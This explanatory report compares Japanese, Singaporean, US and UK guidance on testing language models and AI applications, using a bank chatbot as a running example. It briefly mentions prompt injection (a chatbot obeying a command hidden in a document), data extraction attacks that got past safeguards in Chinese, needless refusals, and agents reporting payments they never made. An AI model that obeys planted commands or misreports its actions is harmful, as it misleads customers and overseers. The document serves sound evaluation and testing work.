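Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that fails once may work later. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore wants testers to set clear criteria for success and a number of repeats, but it doesn't specify either. The guide's annex recommends trying the same attack several times, without giving a number.

The number matters a great deal. If an attack works with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all of *n* tries fail is

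(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 5% of the time would fail ten times in a row with a probability of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so a team that made ten attempts would probably miss the weakness. The team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A criminal who can send the bank's chatbot thousands of messages will make far more attempts.

The guide has no method for expressing such uncertainty, and the sample final report does not give the number of tries behind each of its seven successes, so a reader can't tell whether an attack works every time or once in fifty. The Japan AI Safety Institute also declines to judge whether the example had enough scenarios and attacks, and notes that the team did not always prove that an attack had succeeded. The institute is right to be open about this, but a company that wants an example to copy gets little help in deciding how much testing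 is enough.

The guide uses risk ranks to set how soon a company should repair a weakness, but it gives no rate of successful attacks above which the company should keep its system off the market. A single threshold would make little sense for both a staff chatbot and a medical adviser, but the institute could have asked each company to choose its own before testing, when the company does not yet know which threshold would allow release. As the guide stands, even an unskilled team could complete all 15 steps, though the institute warns that a real attacker may succeed where the red team failed.

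The worked example is also less useful for AI agents, which the institute added to its evaluation guide in July 2026. The final report lists harmful commands as a small risk because the chatbot does not pass its output to other systems, but an agent does so when it sends an email or moves money.

Other Japanese work may eventually let companies compare their systems directly, using common measurements. In *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト*, Sekine (2025) presented a project to build a national safety benchmark for generative AI and invited others to join. Satoshi Sekine works at Japan's National Institute of Informatics and is also affiliated with the Japan AI Safety Institute.

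## How does Singapore's Starter Kit test an AI application?

*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, describes how a company sets a pass mark, builds a set of test prompts, scores the application's answers and compares the result with the mark. IMDA wants the company to decide part of what counts as safe enough before testing, whereas Japan's guide leaves that judgment until after the attacks are over. The kit is voluntary and covers applications that produce text, such as chatbots and summarisation tools. It deals mainly with the last tests before launch, when the filters and other protections are already in place.

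IMDA focuses on applications because they affect the public more directly than the models inside them. It recommends two kinds of test. Output testing examines what a user would see, without looking inside the application. Component testing examines one part, such as a filter, either alone or by switching it off and comparing the results. A company would normally test components after a poor output score, but testing them after a good score is also useful because a chatbot can give the right answer even when it has retrieved the wrong document.

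The kit covers five risks, shown here with examples from the bank's chatbot:

| Risk | Example at the bank | Tests of the whole application |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The chatbot invents a fee | Questions with known answers, and questions outside its subject |
| Bias in decision making | It recommends loans to men more often than to equally qualified women | Comparing errors between groups, and changing one personal detail at a time |
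| Undesirable content | It insults a customer | Harmful prompts, both blunt and subtle, and harmless ones to catch needless refusals |
| Data leakage | It reveals a stranger's balance | Requests for particular records, and for marker phrases planted in the data |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | It obeys a command hidden in a document | Known attack techniques, each paired with a harmful goal |

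Few companies can test everything thoroughly. IMDA suggests listing the ways people will use the application, working out which risks apply to each, and concentrating on those that could injure someone or cause legal or reputational trouble. The other risks still deserve a small test.

### One risk from start to finish

Suppose the bank wants to know how often its chatbot gives customers wrong information. The bank first needs a pass mark. IMDA doesn't set a universal one because an invented fact does more harm in a medical chatbot than in a poetry app. The bank could base its mark on how well its staff answer the same questions, on the chatbot's previous version or on a competitor's product. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default requires 95% safe responses on a set of 1,600 prompts. The bank in this example sets its mark at 90% correct answers.

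For the worst failures, such as producing material that helps terrorists, an application should pass only if it has zero failures on the benchmark. IMDA accepts that an application that passes may still occasionally produce such material.

Next, the bank builds its test data, which consists of questions paired with expected answers. Public benchmarks are of little use because they don't contain the bank's fees. IMDA recommends working with subject experts to include common questions and questions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The bank can write the questions by hand or use software to generate them from its own documents. It also needs questions that the chatbot should decline to answer. The most useful of these sound relevant, such as a request to cancel another customer's card.

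As a minimum, IMDA suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. It presents these numbers as good practice and does not derive them. If the bank asks 150 questions and the chatbot answers 138 correctly, the score is 92%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 150) ≈ 0.043.

The chatbot has passed, but its true accuracy could plausibly be 88%, which is below the threshold. The kit doesn't specify whether the lower end of the range must also reach the threshold.

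Rare failures require far more prompts. According to a footnote in the kit, roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. This figure seems to be wrong. The chance that *n* independent prompts all miss the failure is 0.9999ⁿ, so the number required is

ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000.

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 63%. The correction strengthens IMDA's argument that companies can't find rare failures by brute force and should add red-teaming or simulated conversations.

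The bank must also choose a metric. If the answers are multiple-choice, it can count exact matches. Measures of shared words work for some short answers but punish a good paraphrase. For longer answers, IMDA recommends splitting the text into separate claims and calculating two scores:

precision = accurate claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer / all claims in the expected answer.

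Suppose the expected answer on how to dispute a payment contains five claims. The chatbot makes four claims and three are accurate, so its precision is 75% (three of four) and its completeness is 60% (three of five). A bank might care more about precision, because a customer can ask a follow-up question about missing information but may act on false information. The expected answers need to be thorough, because if the bank counts a claim as accurate only when it appears in the expected answer, a true claim that the answer's writer left out will count as an error.

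Splitting and checking the claims in 150 answers is slow, so the bank may give the work to an LLM judge. IMDA warns that judges can be inconsistent and can favour longer answers, and wants human experts to check a smaller sample. It doesn't specify the sample size or how closely the judge and the experts should agree. A simple agreement rate can mislead. If the bank's staff find five wrong answers in a sample of 50 and the judge passes all 50, they agree on 90% of the answers even though the judge has missed every error.

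Once it has a score, the bank should read the failures. IMDA gives the example of an application that is 99% accurate but dangerous in the remaining 1%. The bank should also break the score down by topic. If most of the 12 wrong answers concern mortgages, it can test separately whether the chatbot finds the right documents and whether it uses them correctly. IMDA compares this kind of chatbot to a student in an open-book exam, who may open the wrong chapter or misread the right one. If the chatbot finds the wrong documents, the bank needs to improve its search. If it misreads the right ones, the bank might tell the model more firmly to rely on them.

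IMDA also recommends repeating tests and reporting the variance and confidence intervals across runs. Repeating the same 150 questions shows how much the chatbot's answers vary, but not whether another 150 questions would have produced a lower score. The bank may then tighten its pass mark, or relax it if the failures are minor or other safeguards deal with them. It must document the evidence for either change, though a manager who wants to launch could still abuse this freedom.

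### The pilot and the consultation

Much of this advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The ground rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required each application to be in use or on its way to launch, and each tester to be independent of the company that built or deployed the application.

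Five of the pilot's case studies show the scale of the tests. Four are in the kit, and the fifth is in the AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025).

| Application | Test material | How the testers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Synapxe's public health chatbot | About 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts | Five-point safety scale, using automated evaluators |
| CheckMate's scam-checking service | Public benchmarks, including samples of 300 and 100 prompts, plus 386 prompts written by people | Software classifiers, an LLM judge and human experts |
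| Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigators | 400 samples, 100 of them with realistic errors added | Precision of the facts in its summaries |
| Fourtitude's customer-service chatbots | 680 adversarial prompts generated from 68 questions, combined with 10 attack techniques | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| Ultra mAinds' platform, tested on translation | 997 sentences | Automatic similarity scores, with people checking a subset |

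Participants found it hard to decide what to test and even harder to find suitable data. The AI Verify Foundation reports that they rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in public-facing applications. Most wrote test sets for their particular use, and many added red-teaming or simulation. At Changi Airport, for example, Guardrails AI tested a chatbot with many simulated conversations and automated judges. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) recommends this method for covering both everyday and unusual questions. Participants most often used human review and LLM judges to score answers. They considered LLM judges necessary at scale, but thought the judges needed careful design and comparison with human scores.

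The pilot is good evidence of the problems testers meet in practice, but weaker evidence that the kit's methods work, because nobody compared them with alternatives or checked whether the tested applications failed less often after launch. It also provides limited evidence about applications like the bank's chatbot, since only five of the 17 applications had external users and 12 involved a person in their work. The case studies in the kit describe methods and lessons but give no failure rates.

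A sandbox that followed in July 2025 has the same limitation. Participants publish their test design, metrics, thresholds, difficulties and effort, but IMDA and AI Verify Foundation promise in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) to keep the participants' results confidential.

More than 60 companies responded to the consultation on the draft kit. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, the draft covered four risks. Version 1.0 added bias in decision making and changed "data disclosure" to "data leakage". It also has the word "reliability" in its title, unlike the draft, which The Straits Times calls *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*. IMDA thanks its contributors by name but doesn't say which comments led to which changes.

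The new part on bias describes two methods. A company can compare the application's error rates across groups, which requires cases with known correct decisions. Without such cases, it can change one detail, such as the applicant's gender, and see whether the decision changes. In the pilot, the testing firm Asenion used the second method on a recruitment tool, testing it with candidates who gave identical answers but differed in gender and race. Asenion applied a US rule of thumb that flags a group whose success rate is below four-fifths of the reference group's. If 50% of the reference group and 30% of another group succeed, the ratio is 0.6, so the tool needs investigation. IMDA also warns that no application can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The bank might have to choose between treating qualified applicants from all groups equally and making its approvals equally reliable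 for each group.

### What Moonshot's grades mean

Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source software, reduces part of the procedure to a few screens. In the example in the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, written for the earlier version with four risks, the user:

1. selects an application and enters an access key;
2. picks a ready-made set of tests, in this case for data disclosure;
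3. connects an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o;
4. names the run and chooses the number of prompts;
5. starts the test and downloads the results.

The results come as a readable report and a more detailed data file in JSON, a standard format that other programs can process. The data file contains each prompt, the application's response and the evaluation of that response. A colleague could use it to grade the responses again and check whether the judge was too lenient.

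The overall grade, from A to E, depends on a final score that Moonshot calculates with a metric suited to the test. The AI Verify Foundation doesn't state in these instructions which scores separate the grades. It says the grades are useful for comparing applications or versions, but tells users to decide for themselves what is acceptable. That caution is necessary because, under the kit's principles, each application needs its own pass mark, which is hard to reconcile with a common scale.

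A grade can also hide the severity of the failures and the size of the test. Two chatbots might each leak information in 5 of 100 responses, but one reveals harmless parts of its hidden instructions while the other gives out customers' card numbers. If the score is the share of responses without a leak, both get the same grade. A third chatbot with one leak in 20 responses would also get that grade, based on a fifth as many responses.

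Moonshot could run only a small part of the kit when version 1.0 came out. IMDA had selected ten core benchmarks for common situations, but six were still in development and only two were available in Moonshot. One of the two, a set of prompt attacks from Meta, alters the application's hidden instructions, so IMDA considers it better suited to testing models than applications. The other, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests for harmful content and was designed for a Western context. There are no core benchmarks for bias or data leakage because these risks depend too much on the particular application.

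### Red-teaming in nine countries

IMDA uses "red-teaming" more narrowly than Japan's institute does. IMDA's red teams examine only what an application writes, and leave attacks on the surrounding computer systems to cybersecurity testers. The red teams may also behave like ordinary users, because an application sometimes gives harmful answers to harmless questions.

The kit's main example is the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which IMDA ran with the organisation Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. The partner institutes came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Experts in fields such as linguistics and cultural studies first listed the forms that biased stereotypes take in each country. They then used the list to guide their tests of language models in their own languages. Singapore announced the evaluation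 report at the AI Action Summit in France, alongside the assurance pilot, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives*.

The testers found that cultural bias was fairly common even in everyday use, when nobody was trying to provoke it. Gender bias came up most often, largely in situations about women and caregiving. Bias about race, religion or ethnicity came next, followed by bias in favour of people from capital cities or richer regions. IMDA gives only this ranking in the kit and refers readers to the evaluation report for details.

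The challenge tested models, not finished applications. The bank can use its results to decide which stereotypes to look for in each language, but not to judge whether the chatbot's instructions and filters stop them. One case in the assurance pilot did test an application's protections, though against leaks rather than stereotypes. Vulcan, a security-testing firm, tried to extract confidential product information from a manufacturer's internal chatbot and found that protections that worked in English could fail in Chinese.

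### The case for testing systems as well as models

Singapore AISI gives the fullest defence of Singapore's approach in a blog post, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026). The institute argues that the same risk takes different forms in a model and in a system. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. An agent might pay the wrong refund or report a payment it never made. A model's high score on a public leaderboard doesn't rule out any of these failures, because the company that built the application has since added its own documents, filters and tools.

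Singapore AISI wants evaluators to use the system as its users would, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations. The test environment must also be isolated, so that a trial refund doesn't move real money. For agents, evaluators should examine the steps as well as the result, and check that the agent's account of its actions is true. The right measure depends on the task. If a bank requires an agent to verify a customer's identity before changing an address, the order of the steps matters. If several routes are acceptable, it is better to check whether the final address is correct.

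The post argues from reasoning and examples, and doesn't compare a model's scores before and after a company builds it into a system. Vulcan's test provides some of the missing evidence. The manufacturer's document search made the chatbot's answers more relevant but also gave it more secrets to leak. Testing the model without the document search would have missed those leaks because the model had no access to the documents.

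The results of system tests are hard to compare because they depend so heavily on the setting. Singapore AISI says that evaluators still need shared reporting standards. Evaluators also lack good benchmarks for fields such as health, law and finance, and reliable ways to analyse the long logs that agents produce. If 100 companies build chatbots on one model, each has to test its own, and many will separately find the same faults in the model. Their tests also wouldn't measure what someone could do with the model outside those chatbots, without the companies' filters.

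## How does the US draft say benchmark tests should be run and analysed?

Before building its chatbot, the bank might use a benchmark to choose between two language models. NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is a voluntary guide to such tests. The American institute, then called CAISI, released the draft on 30 January 2026. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, followed in February and explains the statistics.

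CAISI based the draft partly on its experience of testing frontier models with US companies. It took comments until 31 March, and NIST still lists no final version. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, but some commenters published their own.

The draft has nine practices in three stages:

| Stage | Practice | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | 1.1 Define the objectives | Predict how often each model will answer customers correctly about fees |
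| | 1.2 Select benchmarks that meet them | Check whether a public finance benchmark covers such questions |
| Running the test | 2.1 Design the protocol | Fix the prompts, settings and scoring rules |
| | 2.2 Write the code | Label each version of the test program |
| | 2.3 Run the test and track results | Try five questions, then run all of them |
| | 2.4 Debug | Look for wrong answer keys and needless refusals |
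| Analysis and reporting | 3.1 Analyse the results and quantify uncertainty | Give each score a margin of error |
| | 3.2 Share details and data | Publish the settings and the result for each question |
| | 3.3 Report qualified claims | State which questions the scores apply to |

CAISI describes some of its advice as "emerging" practice, and asked commenters which practices were already established.

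### Objectives and benchmarks

An evaluator should first write down what the test will measure and how people will use the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI also wants evaluators to record whether each benchmark measures the intended ability directly or by proxy. For the bank, accountancy exam questions would be a proxy, because a model could do very well on them and still misread the bank's table of overdraft charges.

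Automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, have answers that a program can check, and stay the same over time. Questions about fees mostly fit this description, although the bank has to update the answers whenever it changes a fee. Benchmarks are less suitable for subjective judgements, such as how well a chatbot treats a distressed customer.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil-rights and civil-society organisations told NIST that this first stage needed the most work. The Alliance had tried out the draft on several language models that recommended houses to buyers, looking for racial bias and steering, which means guiding people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that even a well-run evaluation could miss the most important harms if its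 objectives did not include discrimination.

The organisations want practice 1.1 to cover two kinds of discrimination in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means a system gives a different answer when only a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic changes. Disparate impact means a system's results are worse for a protected group, even if it applies the same rule to everyone. Under practice 1.2, evaluators would record whether a benchmark can detect such differences. The organisations also ask for separate results for each group, human review, and monitoring after release.

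Suppose the bank tests a loan assistant on 1,000 past applications. The assistant reaches the right decision on 90% of the 800 applications from one group and on 55% of the 200 from another. Overall, it is right in 830 cases, or 83%. Neither this score nor its margin of error would show the gap between the groups, which is why separate results matter.

Some of the requests don't fit well in a guide to automated benchmarks. Monitoring a system after release is a separate activity, and NIST can't "require" anything in a voluntary document. But a program can easily change one detail about a person and compare the answers, as in Singapore's Starter Kit, so NIST could add that test without widening the draft's scope. The letter would be more persuasive if it gave figures from the housing test. NFHA reports that people who checked the raw data by hand found invented answers and faulty prompts that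 the automated scoring had missed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also signed the letter, and its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* appears to be the same document.

### Running the test, and how many times

The protocol is the full set of procedures for putting questions to a model and scoring its answers. CAISI gives four principles for designing it: comparability between models, similarity to real use, control of costs, and optimisation of performance (which the UK and the Network call capability elicitation). These principles can conflict. For example, if the bank lets each model reason at length before it answers, the scores will probably rise. But few customers would wait two minutes to learn about an overdraft fee, so a test with the chatbot's real settings would be more useful.

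According to Smith, CAISI considers internet access a particularly important choice because a model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there. Cutting off access prevents this kind of cheating but makes the test less realistic for a product that normally searches the web.

The Network's July 2026 document, which restates much of the draft, adds practical advice on running and debugging tests. Evaluators should label trial runs so that nobody mistakes them for the final run, and compare early results with published scores. The company hosting a model may run a compressed version or limit how much text the model can take in, which may make scores lower than the developer's own.

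Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), another response to the draft, is mainly about how many times to ask each question. CAISI presents this as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers think repeated attempts should be a basic requirement, because an evaluator needs them to find out whether a system is reliable. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. AI agents often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only slightly.

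Repeated attempts also raise the question of what counts as success. Take an agent that completes a task in 70% of attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent. With five attempts, its expected score depends heavily on the rule:

| Scoring rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average share of successful attempts | 70% |
| Pass if at least three of the five attempts succeed | 84% |
| Pass if at least one attempt succeeds | 99.8% |
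| Pass only if all five succeed | 17% |

The third rule suits a programmer who can check each attempt and keep the one that works, while the fourth is closer to what a bank needs from an agent that moves customers' money.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to make reliability a fifth design principle. They divide it into an agent's consistency, its robustness to changed conditions, its ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those it has. They also found that errors in a benchmark can distort these measures more than they distort accuracy. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, some answer keys were wrong, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their failures.

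The researchers call their findings preliminary and used only a few benchmarks, but they make a good case for repeated attempts when a system will act without supervision. For other purposes, the bank may learn more by spending the same money on new questions.

### Accuracy on these questions, or on similar ones

CAISI recommends reporting each score with a confidence interval or standard error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) that the right interval depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all possible questions of the same kind.

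The share of correct answers is a reasonable estimate of both, but the margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because another set of questions might have been harder.

Suppose the bank asks a model 100 questions about fees. The model always gets 80 of them right, always gets 14 wrong, and gets the other six right half the time, so its average score is 83. If the bank cares only about these 100 questions, all the uncertainty comes from the six, and the 95% margin of error for a single run is

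1.96 × √(6 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. If the bank wants to predict how the model will do on similar questions, the margin is about three times as large:

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.074.

The second formula is the usual one, but NIST warns in its summary of the report that this formula makes the margin for benchmark accuracy too wide. The first formula needs more data, because if the bank asks each question only once, it can't tell which answers the model would repeat and which were lucky.

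Repeating the questions improves the estimate of benchmark accuracy much more than that of generalized accuracy. Ten attempts at each question would reduce the margin for benchmark accuracy from 2.4 points to 0.8, but the margin for generalized accuracy only from 7.4 to 7.0. If the bank collects 500 answers from each model, five attempts at each of the 100 questions would give a margin of about 7.0 points for generalized accuracy, while 500 different questions with the same mix of difficulty would give 3.3. This supports CAISI's view that the cost of repeated attempts should be weighed against their benefits, at least when the bank wants to estimate generalized accuracy. The bank still has to repeat questions to find the six that get unreliable answers.

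Neither margin covers every source of error. CAISI warns in practice 3.1 that the prompt format and the test environment can also change a score in ways the statistics may not account for. The choice of questions can cause a similar problem. If the bank's staff made up the 100 questions themselves, customers may ask quite different ones, and the margin for generalized accuracy would apply only to questions the staff might have written.

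### Is a score of 87 better than 83?

Suppose the bank asks two models the same 100 questions once each. The first gets 83 right and the second gets 87. The bank can calculate a 95% Wilson interval for each score, a standard method that works better than the simpler formula when a score is close to 0% or 100%. For a share *p* of *n* answers, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

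This gives about 74% to 89% for the first model and about 79% to 92% for the second.

The intervals overlap, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good. If they were, the first model would probably have had to score too low by chance and the second too high, and both happening together is less likely than either alone. The margin of error for the difference between two scores is therefore smaller than the sum of their separate margins.

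With more questions, overlapping intervals can even accompany good evidence of a difference. Suppose the models get 830 and 870 right out of 1,000. The intervals are about 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, so they still overlap slightly. But the difference is 4 percentage points, and its margin, if the two sets of answers are unrelated, is

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031.

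The true difference is then probably between 0.9 and 7.1 points, so the second model is very likely better. With only 100 questions, the same calculation gives a margin of 9.9 points, and the first model could easily be better.

The bank can get more from its 100 questions because both models answered the same ones. A question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so comparing their answers item by item removes some of the luck in the choice of questions. Suppose the results were:

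| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 82 | 1 |
| First model wrong | 5 | 12 |

The models did equally well on 94 questions. On the other six, the second model was right five times and the first model once. The margin for the difference is now

1.96 × √(5 + 1 − (5 − 1)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 0.047,

less than half the earlier figure of 9.9 points.

A difference of 4 points with a margin of 4.7 is still inconclusive. This formula is also only approximate with so few disagreements, but the bank can do an exact calculation. If the models were equally good, each of the six disagreements would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, is

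2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22.

Researchers usually want this figure to be below 0.05. Even if the models had disagreed on only four questions and the second had been right on all of them, the figure would be 2 / 2⁴ = 0.125. So no pattern of answers with totals of 83 and 87 could meet that standard. With 1,000 questions and a split of 50 to 10, the second model would be clearly ahead, because its lead would be 4 points and the margin of error only 1.5.

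Comparing item by item helps only if the models tend to fail on the same questions. If they had disagreed on 30 of the 100 questions, with the second model right on 17 and the first on 13, the margin of error would have been 10.7 points, slightly wider than before. The bank might still reasonably choose the second model if it costs no more, because 87 is the better score. But it shouldn't tell its board that the test proved the second model is more accurate.

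Comparing many models also increases the number of differences that appear by chance. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, so even if all were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would produce about 12 such differences. NIST lists as an open question how tests of several models should differ from tests of one. Statisticians already have partial answers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one of them, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results a study counts as significant.

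### Separating hard questions from weak models

A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) extends the item-by-item comparison to many language models and repeated attempts. It is a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how able each language model is. In its simplest form for this purpose, the probability *p*ᵢⱼ that language model *i* answers question *j* correctly is given by

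ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ, where *d*ⱼ ~ N(0, σ²).

Here *a*ᵢ is the language model's ability and *d*ⱼ is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, converts a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. The last part means the difficulties follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a spread of σ. Statisticians call the difficulties random effects because the GLMM treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population.

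A language model with an ability of 1.6 has an 83% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly. Its chance is 93% if the difficulty is −1, and 40% if the difficulty is 2. Nobody knows the abilities and difficulties in advance, so software finds the values that best fit the full table of right and wrong answers. If almost every language model fails a question, the software gives the question a high difficulty. If one language model fails many questions that the others answer correctly, it gets a low ability.

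To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the chance of a correct answer over the bell curve of question difficulty. If σ is 2, the language model with an ability of 1.6 would answer about 73% of questions correctly. This is lower than its 83% on a question of average difficulty because very hard questions can lower its chance by much more than the 17 points that very easy ones can add.

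GLMMs can give narrower margins than simpler methods, but they depend on more assumptions. In the equation above, each question is equally hard for every language model. This would be wrong if one developer had trained its model on some of the benchmark's questions, which would then be easy for that model alone. Evaluators can relax this assumption by letting the gaps between language models vary from question to question. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark based on simulated mass-casualty emergencies, did this with a GLMM after having each language model answer every question under nine combinations of prompt and syntax. NIST adds that evaluators can check some of a GLMM's assumptions against the data, which may also expose faults in the benchmark.

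The choice of statistical method can make weak evidence look strong. One comparison in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 or the top-rated human reviewer made more factually correct points about scientific papers. The difference was barely significant when the researchers averaged the results for each paper (*p* = 0.046), but highly significant when they used a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM (*p* < 0.001). They attribute this to the GLMM's greater statistical power, since it uses each point separately. That is plausible, but a GLMM with the wrong assumptions can also produce very small *p*-values. The researchers published both results, which lets readers see how much the significance depends on the method.

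### What NIST found with 22 language models

Keller and colleagues applied these methods to simulated data and to the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

For GPQA-Diamond, NIST compared three ways to estimate generalized accuracy. All three gave each model a similar score. The simple average had the widest margins of error, repeated attempts at each question narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore correctly announce that its model had scored higher than a rival's on GPQA-Diamond without having good evidence that it would also do so on similar questions.

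The GLMM also estimated the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions were harder for the language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of these estimates. Questions labelled "undergrad - hard", "grad - hard" and "expert" had almost the same median difficulty, and the undergraduate ones varied the most. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, a buyer can't assume that a model that does well on "expert" questions will also do well on undergraduate ones.

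Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show that models can have similar average scores on two tests but vary in different ways. In one task, language models answer questions about small tables of data on penguins. In the other, they decide whether logical arguments are valid. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the penguin task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

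Suppose, as an extreme case, that one language model always answers the same 83 of 100 questions correctly, while another has an 83% chance on every question. Asking the first model five times and taking the most common answer would change nothing, so its developer should study the 17 questions it fails. If the only possible answers are "valid" and "invalid" and the attempts are independent, the same procedure would raise the second model's accuracy to about 96%. The Princeton researchers similarly distinguish agents that always fail the same tasks, which a developer can investigate, from agents that fail unpredictably.

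NIST's results are good evidence that GLMMs can reveal patterns that an average hides, but they can't show that a benchmark's questions are representative. Nobody has a list of all the questions that resemble those in GPQA-Diamond, so an evaluator who reports generalized accuracy has to explain what kind of question the result covers and why the benchmark is a fair sample of those questions.

### What the evaluator should publish

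NIST has complained that developers' and researchers' reports of model performance often lack details that readers need to judge whether the results are valid. CAISI's advice, in practice 3.2, is to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The word "consider" makes this a mild request, although item-level results matter a great deal. A reader who knows only that two models scored 83 and 87 can't do the item-by-item comparison above, and has to use the margin of 9.9 points instead of 4.7.

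CAISI also lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to treat releasing them as a condition for any serious safety evaluation of agents. They used a language model to check τ-bench transcripts for broken rules. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

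Under practice 3.3, evaluators should avoid claims that go beyond what they tested, such as "The second model understands banking better." The bank could instead write that, in a single run of 100 questions about fees, the second model answered four more correctly than the first, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. The Princeton researchers would add a warning that a single run can't establish reliability, and a note on whether a person will check the system's work. An accuracy of 90% may be fine for an assistant to the bank's staff, but not for an agent that pays refunds by itself.

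Many of the people who rely on such claims will have no statistical training. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly influence certification, legal compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers. An insurer who sees "83%, plus or minus 7 points" could easily mistake this for a forecast of how often the bank's finished chatbot will be right. The bank would need to explain in plain language that it tested only the model, and only on questions about fees.

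## What do the UK and US say about testing for dangerous capabilities and misuse?

The UK and US institutes have published advice on measuring dangerous capabilities, checking the safeguards that should block them, and finding out whether a model makes people better at harmful tasks. Governments worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons need to know how much a model could help a determined criminal, whereas a bank choosing a chatbot needs to know how well it will usually serve ordinary customers. The help a criminal could get may be far more than a simple benchmark would lead them to expect.

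### How evaluators draw out a capability

An evaluator may want to test whether a model can find a security flaw in a practice program. If the evaluator pastes in the code and asks one question, the model has to answer without running the program. If the model also has a command line, it can run the program, check the results and try again. The same model may score much higher with the command line.

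UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for this kind of work. The institute's Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising its methods, because elicitation is often inconsistent and transfers poorly between models and tasks. The techniques include:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts;
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access;
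- several answers to each question, from which the evaluator picks the best;
- an agent scaffold, which is software that leads the model through repeated rounds of work;
- several copies of the model that criticise each other's answers.

According to research that UK AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. A developer that tests a new model with only a plain prompt could therefore badly underestimate what the model can do.

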